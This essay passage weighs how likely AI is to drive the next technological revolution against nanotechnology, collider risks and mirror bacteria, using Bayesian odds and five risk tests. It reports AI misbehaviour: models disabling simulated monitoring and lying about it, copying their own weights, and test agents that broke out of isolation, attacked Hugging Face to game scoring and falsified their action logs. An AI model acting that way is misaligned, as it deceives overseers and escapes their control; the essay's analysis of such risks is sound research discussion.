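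At this stage AI is exactly as likely as teleportation. The unnamed technologies together have a 54 per cent chance of causing the next revolution, so anyone who takes the foragers' ignorance this seriously should expect it to come from something that isn't on the list.

Now suppose we have evidence about AI that is fifty times likelier if AI is the technology that will set off the revolution than if it isn't. To update the probability, we turn it into odds, multiply by fifty and turn it back:

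- The odds before the evidence are 0.012 to 0.988, or about 0.0121.
- The odds after it are 50 × 0.0121, or about 0.61.
- The new probability is 0.61 ÷ 1.61, or about 38 per cent.

If the evidence has no bearing on the other possibilities, they share the remaining probability in the same proportions as before, and teleportation falls to about 0.8 per cent. AI is now fifty times as likely as teleportation, and that difference comes entirely from the evidence about AI.

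The history still affects the total. If it had led us to put the chance of another revolution at only 45 per cent, the same evidence would have raised the figure for AI to about 23 per cent instead of 38. But a greater chance of a revolution raises the figure for teleportation in the same proportion, so the history gives no reason to favour one technology over the other.

The result also depends on how many candidates share the 36 per cent. The last column of the table shows how many times more likely the evidence must be if AI is the one than if it is not, for AI to have an even chance.

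| Named candidates | AI before the evidence | AI after evidence fifty times likelier | Strength needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6% | 65% | 27 times |
| 30 | 1.2% | 38% | 82 times |
| 100 | 0.36% | 15% | 277 times |
| 300 | 0.12% | 6% | 832 times |

The more speculative technologies we can think of, the stronger the evidence for any one of them has to be. If there are ten times as many candidates, the evidence for each has to be about ten times as strong.

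The number of candidates depends on how we divide them up. A sceptic can lower AI's share by listing nanotechnology three times, as medicine, materials and manufacturing, and an advocate can raise it by dividing AI into ten kinds, which makes 39 entries in all. If the evidence favours all ten kinds equally, AI's total share rises from about 9 per cent to about 84. This is the same problem as with the colours of the books, and we can't learn from the history of farming where one technology ends and the next begins.

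Equal shares are also hard to defend. It would be more reasonable to give teleportation much less than 1.2 per cent from the start, but our reasons would come from physics, so we would already be using evidence about particular technologies.

AI may not be the only candidate with evidence in its favour. If five others on the list of 30 had equally strong evidence, AI's probability would be about 13 per cent. Someone who looks only for evidence about AI will therefore tend to overestimate how much it stands out from the others.

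The factor of fifty is the least certain number in the example, and studying the first farmers may not help people agree on it. Two people could accept the same history and the same list of 30 and still reach very different conclusions. One thinks that what we know about AI is only two times more likely if AI is the one than if it isn't, and puts the chance at about 2 per cent. The other thinks it is five thousand times more likely, and puts the chance at 98 per cent.

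## What sets AI apart from other speculative technologies

The history of farming gives no reason to single out any one unbuilt technology. Evidence for doing that has to come from physics and engineering, from what people are working on, and from how early versions of the technology behave.

Khatchadourian (2015) reports in *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, that in the late 2000s Bostrom was working on a book about existential risks in general. He had sketched chapters on bioengineering, nanotechnology and other topics, but many of these problems came to seem less compelling to him while the chapter on AI kept growing. Eventually he pasted that chapter into a new file, which became *Superintelligence*.

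One author's change of mind is not evidence that AI is dangerous. But Bostrom did not think every speculative technology deserved the same concern. He told Khatchadourian that thinking of something extreme isn't enough, and that we also need "some sufficient reason for updating" the probabilities we assign.

### Five tests

Five questions help to show whether there is such a reason:

1. **Physical possibility.** Do the laws of nature allow the thing that would do the harm? The best evidence is a natural example, as birds were for flight.
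2. **A described route to harm.** Has anyone explained, in steps that others can check, how the technology would cause a catastrophe?
3. **Active development.** Are people spending money and effort on building it?
4. **Partial versions.** Does some of it already work?
5. **Irreversible harm.** Would the damage be impossible to repair afterwards?

Checking whether a technology is physically possible quickly rules out some candidates. If someone describes a specific route, critics can try to refute it, unlike a general feeling of unease. A problem is more urgent when the technology is already being developed, and partial versions are evidence of feasibility that doesn't depend on anyone's theory. Irreversibility matters because if an accident kills everyone, nobody can learn from it.

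If the harm is physically impossible, nothing else about the technology makes it dangerous, so it would be a mistake to add up the passes.

The tests would have worked fairly well for the atomic bomb. In 1933 Szilard could describe a route to harm, but he knew of no suitable element and nobody was building a bomb. By the end of 1939 physicists had split uranium and measured the neutrons it released, and governments were starting to pay for research. Anyone applying the tests would therefore have had reason for alarm almost six years before Hiroshima, but would have given too little weight to Szilard's early worry.

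They would have failed for chlorofluorocarbons, gases that manufacturers began to use in refrigerators around 1930 because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. Manufacturers had been using them for about four decades when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland first described, in 1974, how the gases could destroy the ozone layer.

The table applies the tests to AI and four other technologies.

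| Technology | Physically possible? | Described route to harm? | Active development? | Partial versions? | Irreversible harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | Human level, very likely; far beyond it, less certain | Yes, but disputed | Yes, on a huge scale | Yes, in wide use | Possibly |
| Self-replicating nanotechnology | Probably in some form | Yes, but an accident now looks unlikely | Very little | Simple molecular machines | Yes, if it spread |
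| Collider disaster | Almost certainly not | Yes, several | Colliders are running | Colliders work, with no sign of the harm | Yes |
| Mirror bacteria | Probably | Yes, in detail | Mostly halted | Mirror-image molecules, no cell | Probably |
| Teleporting people | Unknown | Only vaguely | None | Only for states of particles | Unclear |

Teleportation does worst in this comparison. Physicists have teleported quantum states from one particle to another since 1997, but this doesn't move matter. Nobody knows how to do anything similar with the several thousand trillion trillion atoms in a person. A criminal could conceivably teleport a bomb into a city, but that would only change how an existing weapon is delivered.

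### Nanotechnology that copies itself

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined assemblers, microscopic machines that build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He warned that if any that could live off ordinary matter escaped, they might reduce the living world to dust within days, multiplying too fast for anyone to stop them. This became known as the grey goo scenario.

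Bacteria already copy themselves from materials around them, so the idea isn't absurd. But the chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's assemblers were impossible, because mechanical fingers made of atoms would be too fat to handle single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers.

The scenario lost most of its force for a different reason. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler himself explained that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-roaming machines that copy themselves. A factory could stay in one place and use chemicals that people supplied. To make grey goo, engineers would have to add the ability to move about and feed on natural materials. This would be very difficult, and a manufacturer would have little reason to want it. Phoenix and Drexler still favoured a ban on such devices, but thought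 nanotechnology weapons were a bigger problem.

The outcome had looked like a possible accident, but now it looked like someone would have to cause it on purpose. People could discover this only by examining how the machines would work.

It is also useful to ask whether AI developers would have to add the dangerous feature for no good reason. The answer is less comforting for AI, because customers want systems that can make plans and carry them out with little supervision, so companies are building them deliberately. These abilities are also among those a system would need to escape human control.

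### Colliders, and the chance that a safety study is wrong

Around 2000, as physicists prepared to start a new collider at Brookhaven in New York State, some people feared that its collisions might destroy the earth by creating a black hole or a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. They also feared that a collision might push empty space into a more stable state that would spread at nearly the speed of light.

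Physicists reasonably answered that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the earth and other bodies at comparable or higher energies for billions of years. A 2008 safety review of the Large Hadron Collider estimated that cosmic-ray collisions with the earth alone had already matched about a hundred thousand of the collider's experimental programmes.

This argument had a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the earth, whereas one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop such black holes, and found that the survival of these stars ruled out any danger to the earth.

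Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raised a more general problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A safety study gives the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. To get the total chance, we also have to allow for the possibility that it isn't:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a study puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but its argument has one chance in a thousand of being flawed. If the chance of disaster is one in ten thousand when the argument is flawed, the total chance is about one in ten million. That is a hundred times the study's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If a second, independent argument also has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total falls to about 1.1 in a billion on the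 same assumptions.

Ord and his colleagues did not claim that the collider was dangerous, and they praised the safety work as thorough. But experts do make such mistakes. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would hardly react.

Their point also applies to arguments for danger. If an argument for a 90 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe may contain an error, we should move our estimate towards the figure we would accept without that argument.

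The first worry of this kind concerned the atomic bomb. Khatchadourian writes that in 1942 Robert Oppenheimer worried that a powerful enough detonation could ignite the whole atmosphere, and that a later study concluded this was unreasonable with the weapons then in development. Physicists could calculate an answer because they knew the relevant reactions fairly well. Nobody has comparable equations for how an AI will behave, or evidence like that from cosmic rays that the experiment has already happened many times without harm.

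### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life uses almost exclusively one form of each. Its proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium could be extremely dangerous. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it or fight it properly. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it either. If it could live on nutrients that have no handedness, it might spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The scientists thought it would be at least ten years before anyone could build one. They recommended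 that nobody try, and that funders not pay for such work, unless there was compelling evidence that it would be safe.

Some of the signatories had previously worked towards creating mirror cells. Scientists met in Paris in June 2025 to discuss the danger, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating the cells. Much of the remaining argument is about which research to allow. Chemists have already made mirror-image enzymes that can copy mirror DNA, and some mirror-image molecules might be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

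The case for concern about mirror life is strong even though nobody has a mirror bacterium to study. It describes a mechanism that biologists in several fields could check. The scientists did not need to argue that people have failed to foresee earlier revolutions.

Mirror life also shows a weakness in the test of active development. It does poorly on that test partly because the warning persuaded people to stop working on it. If everyone then stopped worrying, somebody might start again. A halt makes the danger less urgent, but it isn't evidence that the technology would be safe.

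### How AI does on the tests

The human brain is strong evidence that human-level intelligence is physically possible. Searle's doubts about computers matter little here, because the capabilities that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists as relevant to a loss of control are all defined by what a system does, whether or not it has experiences.

The brain is not evidence, however, that anything far more intelligent is possible. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage (2015) quotes Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who now chairs the Safety Report (a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts). Bengio suggested that AI research might one day hit a wall of complexity, and mentioned that whales and elephants have bigger brains than ours without being superintelligent. Even if there is such a wall, a machine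 with human abilities might be dangerous, because people could copy it thousands of times and give it more memory.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal, and that most goals are easier to achieve for a system that keeps itself running and acquires resources. A very capable system with the wrong goal could therefore come into conflict with people without hating them. Bengio and colleagues describe a small example of how a system can end up with the wrong goal. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

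This agent was harmless, and a catastrophe would require much more. Bengio and colleagues identify three conditions for losing control of AI: it must have capabilities that could undermine human control, tend to use them that way, and have access to systems where it could do serious harm. In Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024), a critic objects that catastrophe is easy to imagine but requires a lot to go consistently wrong.

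That is a fair reason for lower estimates, but the conditions are not independent. Companies have commercial reasons both to make AI more capable and to give capable AI more access. If the three conditions were unrelated and each had a 30 per cent chance, the chance of meeting all three would be about 3 per cent. If meeting the first raised the chance of each of the others to 60 per cent, the chance of meeting all three would be about 11 per cent.

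AI differs most from the other four technologies in that it is being actively developed. Khatchadourian quotes a leading researcher who said he didn't worry about AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite the reply that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas researchers are already putting enormous resources into making AI more capable. A closer comparison would be a plan to send everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. AI developers have since announced data-centre investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

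The harm may or may not be irreversible. Bengio and colleagues define a loss of control as a situation in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, which includes disasters from which people could recover. Some decisions along the way are also hard to reverse. For example, nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download.

### What the evidence of 2026 adds

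Partial versions of AI provide evidence that nobody had when Bostrom wrote his book. Bengio and colleagues conclude that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control but are improving in relevant ways. In laboratory tests, models have disabled simulated monitoring systems and then made false statements about having done so. In at least one study, a model copied to a new server what it had been told was its own code. But the models usually failed in basic ways or the researchers caught them, and some of the experiments had told the model to achieve its goal "at all costs". These findings show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use or whether it would lead to a catastrophe.

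The Safety Report covers research published before December 2025, and AI has advanced since then. One way to track this progress is through measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task the model is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR bases its estimates on more than a hundred software tasks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the horizon at about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later.

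These numbers are less exact than they look. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the models are becoming too capable for the tasks, so the results increasingly depend on how analysts process the data. Correcting one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, but even a cut that large would leave Opus 4.5's above four hours, so the rise is real. By May 2026 METR had added an early version of the newer Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

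A system with a long horizon can do more work without help, which is one of the capabilities it would need to escape control. But a model that fails half the time might not get far with a plan that needs every step to succeed. The measurements also don't show what a model tends to do without being asked.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR thinks the attack was mainly meant to find out how the automatic scoring worked. Some agents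 recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but still joined in. They also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated.

This is stronger evidence than the laboratory studies, because nobody staged it and the victim was a real company. It shows that many agents can work together for days on something their developers did not want. It also gives some support to Bostrom's doubts about tests, since developers rely on such records to find out what an AI has done.

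It is much weaker evidence about a permanent loss of control. The agents were trying to pass a test, which is far from seizing power. Their activity fell sharply after many of their runs ended. According to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), OpenAI was testing hacking ability without the usual protections, so ordinary users would not have had the same system.

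The investigation had limits too. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published that August, states that evidence of the relevant capabilities is growing but that these capabilities are still insufficient for a loss of control. It cites the Safety Report for this claim, so it is not quite a second opinion. In November, the panel of Stanford's AI100 study, which reviews the field every five years, wrote that AI risks once seen as pure science fiction were emerging, as Smith (2026) reports in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How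 AI Has Entered the Mainstream*. "Emerging" is vague, and the panel's other findings mostly concern problems such as cybersecurity, warfare and fake recordings, which can do great damage without threatening everyone's survival.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both contributed to the Safety Report, think AI is best compared with electricity or the Internet. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI may eventually change society as much as the Industrial Revolution. But they expect this to take decades, because people have to turn new methods into useful products and then reorganise their work around them. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, since they first had to redesign their buildings and methods. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower adoption where mistakes could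 kill people, as in medicine.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a system would get the chance to pursue a disastrous goal. One that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at everyday jobs long before anyone let it run something important. Developers can also monitor a system, limit its access and build in ways to shut it down, so safety doesn't depend only on giving it perfect goals. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that we don't yet know whether the true risk is zero. They recommend making society more resilient, which would help against many other dangers, rather than taking drastic measures to prevent misalignment, such as restricting AI to a few developers.

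The evidence since then is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that AI has spread faster in the United States than the personal computer or the Internet did. However, their figures count anyone who uses AI at all, even for an occasional recipe, and don't measure how far businesses have reorganised their work around it. Studies in the United States and Denmark found no effect on overall employment, as the normal-technology view would predict.

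The Hugging Face incident fits the view in that poor isolation between computers is an ordinary security problem, which engineers know how to reduce. But the agents did the damage during a test inside the company, before any hospital or bank had to decide whether to trust them. This challenges the view, because slow adoption by customers gives little protection against an accident at the developer.

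David Manheim accepts the comparison with earlier technologies but draws a gloomier conclusion. In *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, he argues that farming and industry both harmed most people who lived through their early stages, although later generations benefited. Early farmers had worse diets and more disease, and deaths rose in Britain's industrial towns in the nineteenth century. He thinks technologies that change production or coordination tend to benefit the powerful first. Vaccines and sanitation did good almost immediately because they helped people directly.

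Manheim extended his list of revolutions by asking ChatGPT for the five largest and whether each could plausibly have been bad for most people at first. He admits the question was leading. A reader objected that electricity and telephones brought quick benefits with fewer harms. There are also very few cases, and the skeletal evidence about early farmers is less clear than he suggests. Manheim also isn't sure that earlier technologies are the right reference class, since the arrival of a more intelligent species might be a better one.

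Still, his argument uses farming better than the historical-ignorance argument does. It relies on what happened to people after they took up farming, which archaeologists can study, and it would hold even if the first farmers had foreseen everything. If he is right, we should prepare for a painful transition even if we accept Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But humanity survived the transitions to farming and industry, so they are evidence of hardship and not of extinction.

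### Thorstad and the intelligence explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself until it far surpasses us. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that this extraordinary claim requires very good evidence and that its defenders have not provided it.

Bostrom's own formula makes the dispute easier to follow. As Brundage explains, Bostrom treats the growth of intelligence as the effort that goes into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Suppose an AI does all the research on itself, so that the effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. What happens next depends on the difficulty:

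- If the difficulty stays the same, the rate of growth is proportional to I, and intelligence grows exponentially.
- If the difficulty rises in proportion to I, intelligence grows by the same amount every year.
- If the difficulty rises in proportion to I², growth slows down.

Thorstad gives several reasons to expect the difficulty to rise. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. By the 2010s, for example, doubling the number of components on a computer chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If AI did 90 per cent of the research instantly but the other 10 per cent took as long as before, the whole process would be only ten times faster. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, as in chess.

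Others have raised similar doubts. Brundage quotes Hanson's view that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. He also mentions Katja Grace, who found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it advance faster.

METR's time horizons have doubled every seven months on average since 2019, and about every three months since 2024 according to its January estimates. But companies also spent far more money and computing power on AI during those years. Exponential progress is compatible with rising difficulty when effort also grows exponentially, so these trends don't refute Thorstad, and progress could slow when spending slows. To test his view, we would need to know how much progress AI makes when it contributes most of the effort itself.

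If Thorstad is right, the most dramatic scenarios become much less likely, and people will probably have more time to notice and correct problems. That would substantially reduce the danger but not remove it, because none of the three conditions for losing control requires an intelligence explosion. A large number of gradually improving systems could also meet them.

### Whether concern about AI needs the foragers

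The case for concern about AI doesn't depend on the hunter-gatherer comparison. AI does well on the tests because companies are building it on an enormous scale, its partial versions sometimes act against their developers' wishes, and researchers have described how this could become catastrophic. Mirror life has at least as clear a route to harm, but scientists have mostly stopped working towards it. The evidence about AI is enough to justify studying its dangers and taking precautions before the systems become more capable, though it doesn't give a reliable probability of catastrophe. Narayanan, Kapoor and Thorstad give good reasons for a lower estimate, and answering them requires better evidence about AI.

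The recent history of AI is a much closer precedent for our poor foresight than farming. The AI100 panel observed that few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where AI would be in 2026, although people at that time had the concept of AI, a written record and a strong interest in getting the answer right.

Farming is more useful as a warning that these tests can miss dangers. Sowing grain was physically possible, early cultivators were already doing it, and its consequences became almost impossible to undo once populations had grown. But nobody could have described how growing barley would lead to epidemics and kings, so on that test farming would have looked harmless, as the gases in refrigerators did until 1974. That is a reason to keep watching technologies that nobody worries about, but AI isn't one of them, since people have been describing the dangers of thinking machines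 since 1863.
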